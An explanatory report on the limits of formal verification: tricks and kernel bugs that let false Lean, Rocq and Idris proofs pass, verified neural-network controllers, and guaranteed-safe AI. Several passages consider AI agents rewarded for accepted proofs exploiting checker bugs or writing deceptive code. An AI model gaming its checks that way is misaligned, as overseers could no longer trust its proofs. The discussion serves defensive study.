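| File | List of axioms | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4, with an honest proof | empty | accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5, from an added axiom | shows the axiom | rejects |
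| 2 + 2 = 5, using `sorry` | shows `sorry` | rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5, with the kernel switched off | empty | rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5, in a number system that contains only 0 | standard | accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5, with a different meaning for `+` | empty | accepts |
| 1 is prime, with a faulty definition of "prime" | standard | accepts |

The last three files contain valid proofs of misleading statements, and only a reader can catch them.

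A less visible assumption comes from native evaluation, the method behind Lean4Agent's main theorem, in which Lean accepts the output of compiled code as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a string function that, for extreme inputs, gave one answer by its logical definition and another when compiled. The security firm found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean could prove both answers and, from that contradiction, anything, including Fermat's theorem, even though the kernel worked correctly. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. The list of axioms shows when a proof uses native evaluation, and independent checkers can't confirm such a proof because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

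Idris has its own escape hatches. Idris 2's *Builtin* documents three, here with slightly simplified types:

```idris
believe_me     : a -> b         -- treat any value as having any type
assert_total   : a -> a         -- trust that this terminates
assert_smaller : a -> b -> b    -- trust that the second value is smaller
```

Each has honest uses. With `assert_smaller`, for example, a programmer can get the textbook sorting function past the termination checker. But Idris doesn't check whether the assertion is true. It rejects `falsehood = falsehood` when termination checking is on, yet it accepts this:

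```idris
falsehood : Void
falsehood = assert_total falsehood
```

`%default total` doesn't exclude `believe_me` either, because Idris treats the function as total. The documentation warns that `believe_me` can cause "segfaults or worse". Reviewers have to search the source code for these names, including in libraries, since both spidr and TensorType use escape hatches internally.

### The type of all types

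Idris has a deeper problem, which no search for suspicious names would find. In a dependently typed language, types are values too, so they need a type of their own. Idris calls it `Type`, and `Type` is itself one of the values of `Type`. The other languages avoid this circle:

```text
Idris 2:   Int : Type     Type : Type
Lean:      Int : Type     Type : Type 1     Type 1 : Type 2     ...
```

The logician Jean-Yves Girard showed that `Type : Type` makes a logic inconsistent. His paradox is related to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. An ordering is well-founded if nobody can go down it forever. If one type contains all types, including itself, we can collect all well-founded orderings and arrange them by size. This arrangement is itself a well-founded ordering, so it belongs to the collection and has a place below itself. From there we can go down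 forever, which contradicts well-foundedness.

Chan and Weirich (2025) note in *Bounded First-Class Universe Levels in Dependent Type Theory* that if a type can contain itself, all types have values, including those that stand for false statements. They list Rocq, Agda, Lean and F* among the proof assistants that prevent this by using a hierarchy of types, where each level contains only the levels below it.

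*Hurken's Paradox in Idris* (donovancrichton, 2022) carries out a short version of the paradox in about thirty lines of Idris, with termination checking on and no escape hatches. The program constructs a value of type `Void` and uses it to prove that true equals false. Idris's developers write in the documentation that Idris 2 currently has `Type : Type`, and they intend to change this. The program is older than the current release, 0.8.0, but it contains no recursive calls, so the stricter recursion checks added since then give no reason to expect a different result.

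A program that ran this false proof would loop forever, but Idris erases many proofs before the program runs. In the tool-call example, the evidence that a path lies inside the workspace has quantity 0, so Idris erases it. A programmer could derive that evidence from the paradox, and the program would delete a file outside the workspace without ever looping.

Idris's types still catch the ordinary slips people use them for, such as transposed weights or an approval used twice, because nobody writes Girard's paradox by accident. But passing the type checker is weak evidence that code is correct when the author is a programmer who wants to deceive or an AI agent rewarded whenever the code compiles. A team that needs stronger evidence could prove the critical property again in Agda or Lean.

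### Bugs in Rocq's and Lean's kernels

Lean and Rocq have logics designed to be consistent, but their implementations can have bugs. In March 2026, a Claude-assisted search found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, the system used for Anthropic's 239 no-crash theorems.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and its list of axioms looked clean. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`. According to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, the developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report (*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026).

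The kernel skipped a type check when handling nested data types, such as a tree whose nodes contain lists of trees. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does make this check, so a program could exploit the bug only by bypassing the front end and sending its definition directly to the kernel.

The disproof also passed nanoda, which Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, presents as a sign that an independent recheck was not enough against the flaw. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda did not have the same bug; the disproof exploited a second, unrelated one. Someone else had reported that bug and nanoda's developer had just fixed it, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

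The Collatz bug was one of several that summer:

| Lean version | Date in 2026 | Soundness bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | one in the kernel, found with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | the Collatz bug |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | three more, and a possible fourth |
| 4.34.0 | 14 September | two in the kernel and one in the runtime system |

The first of these gave an attacker nothing new, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), because a hostile program inside the same process already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Besides the Collatz bug, the August list in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) marks one other that could get past a check in a separate process if the user ran only the official kernel. Daniel Selsam, who built Certigrad and now works at OpenAI, found the September bugs with the company's internal models. Nanoda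 also accepted one of the bogus proofs that used these bugs, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Triggering the runtime bug required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

### How much a second checker helps

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz affair by criticizing the design of systems like Lean. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) objects that they put too much into the kernel. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few axioms and laboriously derive data types and recursive functions from them, so an error in those derivations can't make the logic inconsistent. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Lean and Rocq instead build these features into the kernel and keep a full record of each proof, partly so that other programs can recheck it. Paulson compares this practice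 to towing a spare car that breaks down at the same moment as the first, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the kernel had missed.

Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional mistakes that Selsam's first search found in Lean's kernel. This answered Paulson only in part, because these were test cases from people looking for bugs, and his point about proofs that someone had actually believed still stood.

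A second checker protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. Suppose an accidental error has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past each checker. If the two checkers fail independently, the error has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past both. But an attacker can look for a bug in each checker and build one proof that exploits both, as the Collatz disproof did. If finding each bug takes a week, defeating two checkers takes about two weeks, plus the time needed to combine the exploits.

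Checkers may not be independent either. lean4lean, another checker, had the Collatz bug because its code for data types was a port of the official kernel's. Mario Carneiro, who develops lean4lean, is proving that it implements Lean's logic correctly. The proof did not yet cover data types, and de Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

Since then, Lean's developers have moved towards checkers that are themselves verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds, using roughly 30% fewer instructions than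 the official kernel.

The proof about con-leche doesn't cover Lean's compiler or runtime system, which con-leche needs in order to run. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both programs give a wrong result. Lean 4.35 includes con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs a proof through all of them.

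For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's manual recommends comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submission proves exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. It builds the submission in isolation so hostile code can't tamper with the checkers. This stops every trick in Sonny's table as long as the trusted file is right. If that file contains `looks_like_goldbach`, all the kernels will correctly accept the proof.

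Size is another limit. Some Lean projects now exceed 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the current method of exporting a whole project for other checkers doesn't scale that far.

### lean-zip: a proved program on unproved foundations

All of this concerns whether a theorem is true. A team that runs a proved program also depends on the code underneath it. In early 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, in a project led by Kim Morrison. They also proved that decompression undoes compression. In simplified form:

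```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :      -- under a gigabyte
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem covers every file under a gigabyte and every compression setting. That April, Gopinathan, who later traced the Collatz bug, had a Claude agent attack the library. According to the original report by kirancodes, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan first removed all the theorems and documentation, in case signs that the code was verified made the agent give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105,823,818 inputs.

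No memory errors were found in the library's Lean code, but one was found in Lean's runtime system, which is written in C++. When a program requests memory for an array, the runtime adds a few bytes for its own records. If the request is close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to a tiny number. The runtime then reserves only a few bytes, and the program may write far more data than they can hold. The bug was in every version of Lean up to that point, so it could affect any Lean program that let outsiders choose the size of an array.

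The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's ZIP archive reader. A ZIP file's header gives the size of its contents, and the reader requested that much memory without first comparing it with the size of the file, as the standard `unzip` program does. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop. The agents had not proved anything about the archive reader.

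The unchecked size in the archive reader let a malicious file reach the bug in the runtime. Neither fault contradicts the theorem, because in Lean's logic a `ByteArray` is a sequence of bytes and memory cannot run out. Anthropic's no-crash theorems about machine code do cover such failures, because they allow for Linux failing to provide memory.

Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda and publishes as ammkrn, lists three things besides the runtime that a compiled Lean program depends on. Lean's compiler has to translate the program to C correctly, and a C compiler has to translate that to machine code correctly. For speed, programmers can also replace a Lean function with a hand-written one, usually in C, and nothing proves that the two agree. Trail of Bits' string function was a mismatch of this kind, and it produced a false theorem. In an ordinary program, the same mismatch could leave the theorem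 true but make the program return the wrong text.

The fuzzing is nevertheless good evidence that proof works where people apply it. Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 test of the CompCert compiler, which found no bugs in its verified optimisations but did find some in its unverified front end. The theorem has also been useful since the fuzzing, because agents have repeatedly rewritten lean-zip to make it faster and Lean rechecks the proof after each change. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a Rust library, though it used more memory and other libraries were faster still. Lean would have rejected a faster version that lost data, but the theorem doesn't cover memory use, so a version that used ten times the memory could have passed.

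### Rare bugs and systems that search for them

The record supports defenders of proof assistants who say that soundness bugs are rare, that developers fix them within hours or days, and that honest users almost never run into them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few bugs that mattered for Lean's soundness over many years. The three bugs fixed in September all needed deliberately constructed input.

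The number was low partly because few people were looking. Lean's release notes list eight soundness fixes in the eight weeks from 22 July, most of them for bugs that people found with AI. Breitner calls the increase a short spike, which would fit if the new tools are using up a limited stock of old bugs. The fixes and new checkers have left Lean sounder than it was in the spring. But developers are also rewriting parts of the kernel, which can introduce new bugs, and the people looking for bugs probably include some who don't intend to report them.

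The greater worry is that an AI agent told to prove a theorem will find it easier to exploit the checker. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unprompted, only stunts that made it look that way, but such an exploit might be hard to notice. Experts examined the Collatz disproof within days because the result was sensational. A false proof that some file parser never reads past the end of its input would look like thousands of valid ones. Kleppmann argues that a checker makes a language model's mistakes harmless, but his argument doesn't cover exploits by a model that training has rewarded for every accepted proof, valid or not. Lean's manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

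Fixing a kernel also doesn't validate the proofs that the old version accepted. Brossard notes that if a company had used Lean to produce evidence for a certificate under DO-178C, the evidence would be in doubt until someone rechecked it with the corrected kernel. That takes much less work than repeating a test campaign, because a computer can check the existing proofs in minutes or hours. But the company has to keep the proofs in a form that later checkers can read, and someone has to be responsible for rechecking them.

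For software around a language model, wrong statements and unproved code are probably still the more common problems, and neither requires an attacker. Around one in eight of OpenAI's Lean files left out the main theorem, and both faults that fuzzing found in lean-zip were outside its proofs.

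## A neural network inside a proved system: the Vehicle car controller

Every proof so far has been about conventional software. A neural network can also be part of a proof, if someone can state exactly what conditions its output must satisfy and the network is small enough to check. Vehicle is a language and compiler for such proofs. Its standard example is a proof about a mathematical model of a car, which never leaves the road while a network steers it in a crosswind.

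### Metres outside the network, scaled numbers inside

A car's safety is a matter of metres and wind speeds, but a network works on lists of numbers that usually have no units. Programmers therefore put conversion code before and after the network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, split a safety proof for such a program into three parts:

1. If the component that steers has a certain property, stated in metres, the car stays on the road.
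2. If a network has a matching property, stated in scaled numbers, then the network and its conversion code together have the property in metres.
3. The actual network has the property in scaled numbers.

A proof assistant such as Agda suits the first part, which needs induction over time. It is poorly suited to the third, because the largest networks that people have verified entirely inside a proof assistant have a few hundred neurons. Specialised network verifiers handle far larger networks but can't do the induction. Neither kind of tool is good at the second part, which Daggitt and colleagues call the "embedding gap". Engineers usually write the property three times, for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and can rely only on their own judgement that the three versions agree. With Vehicle they write it once, in physical units, and the compiler produces the version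 each tool needs.

### The road, the wind and the sensor

The example adapts a 1990 problem by Boyer, Green and Moore, who used a conventional controller. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line. The theorem is that if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per time step, and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres, the car never leaves the road.

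The network has three layers. It receives the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. In simplified form, the Agda model of one time step is:

```agda
wind'     = wind + shift                        -- shift: at most 1 either way
position' = position + velocity + wind'
sensor'   = position' + error                   -- error: at most 0.25 either way
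velocity' = velocity + controller [ sensor' , sensor ]
```

The proof needs the network to satisfy one inequality. If x₀ is the current reading, x₁ is the previous one and both are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then

|controller(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

The expression 2x₀ − x₁ equals x₀ + (x₀ − x₁), which is where the car would be at the next step if it moved as far as it did in the last one. The network's output has to cancel this to within 1.25 metres. If the readings are 1 and then 1.5, the car is heading for 2, so the output must lie between −3.25 and −0.75. The formula x₁ − 2x₀ would cancel it exactly, so the problem doesn't really need a network. Daggitt and colleagues call it a toy scenario.

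### Why the car never leaves the road

The inequality covers a single step, and induction extends it to a drive of any length. Call the car's previous position p₁, its current position p₂ and its next position p₃. The old velocity and the wind together moved the car from p₁ to p₂, and they would move it the same distance again. The network's output c and the new wind shift d change this, so

p₃ = p₂ + (p₂ − p₁) + c + d.

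The sensor readings differ from the true positions by errors e₁ and e₂, so x₁ = p₁ + e₁ and x₀ = p₂ + e₂. Substituting these gives

p₃ = (c + 2x₀ − x₁) − 2e₂ + e₁ + d.

The network keeps the bracketed quantity below 1.25. The other terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so the car is less than 3 metres from the centre and therefore still on the road. Its next sensor reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the inequality applies again at the following step. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, its first two positions are well inside the limits, and the same argument covers every later step.

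### From metres to two queries

The inequality looks much the same in Vehicle's language, where `x ! 0` is the first entry of `x`:

```text
@network controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

safeInput x  = -3.25 <= x ! 0 <= 3.25 and -3.25 <= x ! 1 <= 3.25
safeOutput x = -1.25 < controller x ! 0 + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 < 1.25

@property safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The language is dependently typed, so a specification that reads a third entry of `x` doesn't compile. In the example, conversion code scales readings between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1, which turns 3.25 metres into (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625. Vehicle works this scaling into the property and produces two queries for the verifier Marabou. One of them is:

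```text
0.09375 <= x0 <= 0.90625
0.09375 <= x1 <= 0.90625
16 x0 - 8 x1 + y0 <= 2.75
```

Marabou searches for inputs `x0` and `x1` that satisfy all three lines when `y0` is the network's output. Such inputs would be a counterexample in which the controlled quantity is −1.25 or less. The other query covers cases in which that quantity is 1.25 or more. If neither query has a solution, the network has the property. If either does, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres for the engineer.

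### How a verifier checks a network

Marabou is an SMT solver built for neural networks. Many of the networks it checks consist of ReLU units. If we fix which units receive a negative number and so return zero, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to check. But each unit doubles the number of combinations, so 30 units have more than a billion.

Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network with an input x between −1 and 1:

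h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the verifier has to show that y is never more than 1.5. There are three ways to try:

| Method | Calculation | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Pass intervals through the layers | h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1 | 2 |
| Split into two cases | if x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0; if x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 | 1 |
| Pass straight lines through the layers | h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 | 1 |

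Intervals fail because they allow h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which can't happen. Splitting rules this out but gives the verifier a second case to check. The lines express the bounds in terms of x, and the x terms cancel when the verifier adds them.

The best current tools propagate linear bounds through the layers on a GPU and split into cases only where the resulting bound is too loose. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no split. In a deep network the bounds loosen from layer to layer, so more units are left undecided, and in the worst case each undecided unit doubles the work. A wider range of inputs also loosens the bounds and leaves more units undecided.

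### How large a network can be

Developers of these tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered all 18 questions about it. The questions ranged from allowing changes to one pixel to allowing slight changes in all 150,528 input values.

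The same tool answered only 61.5% of 200 questions about two vision transformers, which have about 70,000 parameters and are about 2,000 times smaller. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle, because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the benchmark's organisers had removed the easy questions. ACT, a lower-ranked tool, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and this benchmark contains almost no false properties that could expose a bad proof.

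Verification of small networks has clearly improved. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons each. When researchers first verified them, a question took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Researchers can now use any of three tools to answer all 186 questions within about two minutes per question.

Making a network wider can still make it harder to verify. Widening one image classifier raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of questions that the verifier α,β-CROWN couldn't settle in 1,000 seconds rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

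### What Agda takes on trust

When Marabou has finished, Vehicle writes the property as an Agda type. In simplified form:

```agda
safe : ∀ x → ∣ x ! 0 ∣ ≤ 3.25 ∧ ∣ x ! 1 ∣ ≤ 3.25
     → ∣ controller x + 2 * (x ! 0) - x ! 1 ∣ < 1.25
safe = checkVehicleProperty      -- look up the verifier's stored result
```

Agda receives neither the network's weights nor a proof about them. It calls Vehicle, which looks up Marabou's stored result and compares a fingerprint of the network file with that of the file Marabou checked. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof stops compiling. The complete argument therefore rests on several kinds of evidence:

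| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| If the network satisfies the inequality, the car stays on the road | An inductive proof that Agda's type checker accepts |
| The two queries match the inequality in metres | Vehicle's compiler, whose translation method has its own proof in Agda |
| Neither query has a solution for this network | Marabou, an SMT-based verifier |
| The stored result belongs to this network file | Vehicle's fingerprint check |
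| The wind, the sensor and the car behave as in the model | Assumption |
| The car runs this file, and rounding makes no difference | Assumption |

The assumptions about the physical world are stronger than they look. The theorem assumes a limit on how fast the wind changes, but not on how strong it becomes. If the wind speed rises by 1 at every step, after 200 steps the wind alone would move the car 200 metres sideways per step. The theorem still holds, because the car in the model can steer against any wind and change its sideways velocity instantly. A real car can do neither, and would be blown off the road.

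Engineers can test the assumption that the sensor's readings are within 0.25 metres of the truth. But even if 10,000 independent readings all meet it, the rate of larger errors could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the 3/*n* rule. At one reading per second, that is up to about one error per hour, and any of them could take the car off the road.

### Four proof assistants and a drug dose

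In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) connected Vehicle to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda, and proved the car safe in all four. The induction covers any number of time steps, whereas tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together, without a proof assistant, can typically guarantee safety for a few hundred at most.

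This kind of proof doesn't require dependent types, since Vehicle also connects to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, which don't have them. Dependent types mainly help with tensors, because Agda and Rocq can check a tensor's shape as part of its type. In Isabelle, Vehicle makes the network's property an explicit assumption of a group of theorems instead of a global axiom, so it's clear which results depend on the verifier. But the connections to Isabelle and Imandra don't yet include the fingerprint check, so a proof there could still be accepted after the network changes.

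The paper's second case study is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. A network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units chooses each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The theorem is that the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives.

For this, the network must choose each dose so that the concentration stays within the limit even when the dose peaks. If the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 12, the new dose may add at most 8 at its peak. Marabou checks this property. The rest of the proof is about 1,200 lines of Rocq. It uses calculus to find the peak because the concentration changes smoothly, unlike the car, which moves in steps. The proof assumes that the device waits at least until one dose has peaked before giving the next.

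The Rocq proof works for any positive rates at which a body absorbs and eliminates the drug, as long as the two rates differ, but Marabou's result holds only for the rates it was given, so a patient with other rates needs a new check. The specification also covers only patients within certain limits, such as an age of 18 to 89 and a weight of up to 100. It rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy the theorem.

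### Training towards the inequality

Networks often fail to learn a property like the car's inequality from examples alone. Vehicle can therefore translate the property into a loss function, which measures how badly the network violates it. During training, the network is adjusted to reduce this loss. The rules for this translation are called a differentiable logic.

In one such logic, DL2, the statement a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), and "and" becomes addition. Suppose the car's readings are 1 and then 1.5, and the network returns −0.5. The controlled quantity is then −0.5 + 3 − 1 = 1.5. It should be at most 1.25 and at least −1.25, so the loss is

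max(1.5 − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − 1.5, 0) = 0.25 + 0 = 0.25.

Training pushes the output down until it reaches −0.75, where the loss is zero.

Other logics translate "and" differently, and the choice affects what the network learns. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them in Rocq, with particular attention to shadow-lifting, the property that the value of "A and B" improves whenever either part does. If A has the value 0.5 and B has 0.9, the Gödel logic takes the smaller value, 0.5, and raising B to 1 does not change the result. The product logic multiplies the two values, so the same change raises the result from 0.45 to 0.5.

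| Logic | "A and B" becomes | Improving either part helps | Repeating a condition changes nothing | Grouping makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller value | no | yes | yes |
| Product | the product | yes | no | yes |
| DL2 | the sum | yes | no | yes |
| STL | an average weighted towards the worst value | yes | yes | no |

Varnai and Dimarogonas had already proved that no logic can have all three properties in the last columns. In DL2, for example, writing a condition twice doubles its weight in training.

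Affeldt and colleagues used dependent types to prevent formulas from containing operations that the chosen logic lacks. While formalizing the logics, they found and corrected errors in earlier papers and supplied missing parts of the proofs about shadow-lifting. Their theorems are about the translation and don't guarantee that training will succeed. Training computes the loss only at sampled inputs, and it can stop before the loss reaches zero even at those inputs. The network that chooses vancomycin doses was trained with such a loss, and Marabou still had to verify it afterwards.

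### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Vehicle's specifications treat a network's numbers as real numbers, but computers round them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore get slightly different outputs if they add in different orders.

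A tiny rounding difference matters for the car because the four limits in its proof add up to exactly 3. If the controlled quantity never exceeds 1.2499999 in exact arithmetic but reaches 1.2500001 on the car's computer, the car may be a ten-thousandth of a millimetre over the edge. That is harmless, but the next sensor reading could be just above 3.25, outside the range that Marabou checked, and the induction would no longer work. Engineers could avoid this by requiring 1.2 instead of 1.25 and showing separately that rounding changes the output by less than 0.05. That is harder for networks that store their numbers in as few as 4 bits to save memory, and Daggitt and colleagues regard the general problem as open.

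The organisers of VNN-COMP had a similar difficulty. They used to accept counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 they required inputs to satisfy the conditions exactly and ran every counterexample through the same version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on rounding. One competing tool, PyRAT, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

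### A verifier's word

If Marabou had a bug and wrongly reported that a query had no solution, Agda would accept the result and the theorem about the car could be false. At VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, and Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it with Claude Code in two months.

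Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it. But a false proof can go unnoticed, because usually nobody knows the right answer and the judges rely on another tool to find a counterexample. For this reason, the designers of one benchmark hid counterexamples in it.

A better remedy is for the verifier to produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small, trusted program can check, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs. The competition's organisers hope to require certificates eventually. Imandra already has a proved checker for certificates from Marabou, but Daggitt and colleagues have not yet connected it to Vehicle.

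### Pictures that no inequality describes

The car's inputs are two distances, so "every reading within 3.25 metres" describes exactly the situations that matter. Camera images of stop signs or runways have no such description. For images, verifiers usually prove a narrower property called robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel of a given picture changes by no more than a small amount.

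A network's answer can be provably robust and still wrong. For example, it may mistake a particular stop sign for a speed limit, and keep doing so however the picture is changed within the proved limits. Researchers therefore report the share of test pictures for which the answer is both correct and provably robust. The narrower of the two classifiers above labelled 83.5% of the unchanged pictures correctly, but only 66.0% of its answers were both correct and provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. These figures rely on labels that people gave the pictures in advance, which a car on the road doesn't have, and snow or a sticker changes the picture by far more than 2/255.

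Networks that weren't trained for robustness often lack it. The competition included 45 robustness properties for three traffic-sign recognition networks, the most accurate of which labels 96% of German test signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

A second network can help to describe larger changes. One benchmark is based on an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A generator network takes four numbers, for the aircraft's position, its heading and two features of the surroundings, and produces a picture for the steering network. The verifier checks the two networks as one over ranges of the four numbers, and nine tools answered all 60 of the benchmark's questions. The results cover every picture the generator can produce within those ranges, but a real camera may produce others.

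The safeNLP benchmark applies a similar approach to sentences. It includes a small network that should recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Researchers paraphrased each question automatically, converted the paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The verifier checks whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this and a medical data set, the best tools proved 418 of 1,080 such properties and refuted 662. But a box contains many points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be something no user could type. A proof also doesn't cover a rewording that falls outside the box.

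## Language models without a specification: ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Marabou could check the car's controller because an inequality over two distances captures what the controller has to do. In 2024 a British government agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to get guarantees for far more capable AI through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The guarantees were to cover the AI's effects in the world as well as its outputs. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, and its newest projects aim to prove that software and hardware are secure.

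### Why the car's method stops short of language models

The car's network has three layers and takes two numbers as input. Some transformers with about 70,000 parameters are already hard for verifiers to handle, and large language models have hundreds of billions.

The inputs are a separate problem, as they were with camera images. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. A verifier can cover many inputs at once by calculating bounds for a region, but nobody knows a simple region that contains the prompts people will type and little else. An agent's input also includes web pages and files, which an attacker may have written.

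Even a verifier without these limits would need a formula to check. Developers want a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless. A formula for "honest" could require every claim to be true, which would take a formal description of everything people ask about. Or it could require the model to believe what it writes, which would take an exact definition of what a network believes. "Helpful" depends on what the user wants, which they may not have fully explained. "Harmless" depends on what people later do with the answer. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, points out that a chatbot's reply may end up in a political speech or in an email to anyone in the world, and that a genuine photo can mislead people when shown out of context.

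### A valid answer that could hurt someone

Suppose a customer of an online pharmacy wants a refund for a damaged pack of vitamins, and also asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and combining it with ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding. The pharmacy's agent has to answer in JSON and may refund at most £50. Ordinary software parses the model's text and either builds a value of this type or rejects the text:

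```idris
record Answer where
  constructor MkAnswer
  refund  : Nat                  -- in pence
  reply   : String
  0 small : LTE refund 5000      -- evidence: at most £50
```

The model writes:

```json
{ "refund": 1250,
  "reply": "Yes, you can safely take ibuprofen with warfarin." }
```

This is valid JSON with the right fields, and the refund is £12.50, so the software accepts it. It satisfies the type, but the advice is false and could put the customer in hospital. A Cedar rule on refunds would also allow the call.

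A condition that any reply about medicines must contain the word "pharmacist" would be too weak, because the reply "It's safe, so there is no need to ask a pharmacist" would satisfy it. In a better design, the model only picks two drugs, and the software looks them up in a table of interactions that pharmacists have approved and replies with the matching text. The type can then guarantee that the customer receives an approved text. But the agent can no longer answer questions outside the table, and the model may still pick the wrong drug if the customer writes only "my blood thinner".

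### The advocates' case

Advocates of provable safety make a similar trade on a much larger scale. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should build systems whose safety can be proved. Critics often object that no algorithm can verify every program. Omohundro answers that people only need to verify the programs that engineers have designed for verification.

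On this view, nobody has to understand how the AI works internally either. An untrusted AI can produce a program, a chip design or a plan together with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple checker accepts or rejects the proof. Anyone can run the checker, so people who distrust the AI, its developer and each other can still rely on the result. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

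David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues turned the idea into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of whatever the AI can affect, including what people don't know about it.
- The safety specification states which outcomes in that model are unacceptable and how unlikely they have to be.
- The verifier checks an AI's output, or the policy by which it will act, and issues a certificate that the specification holds in the world model.

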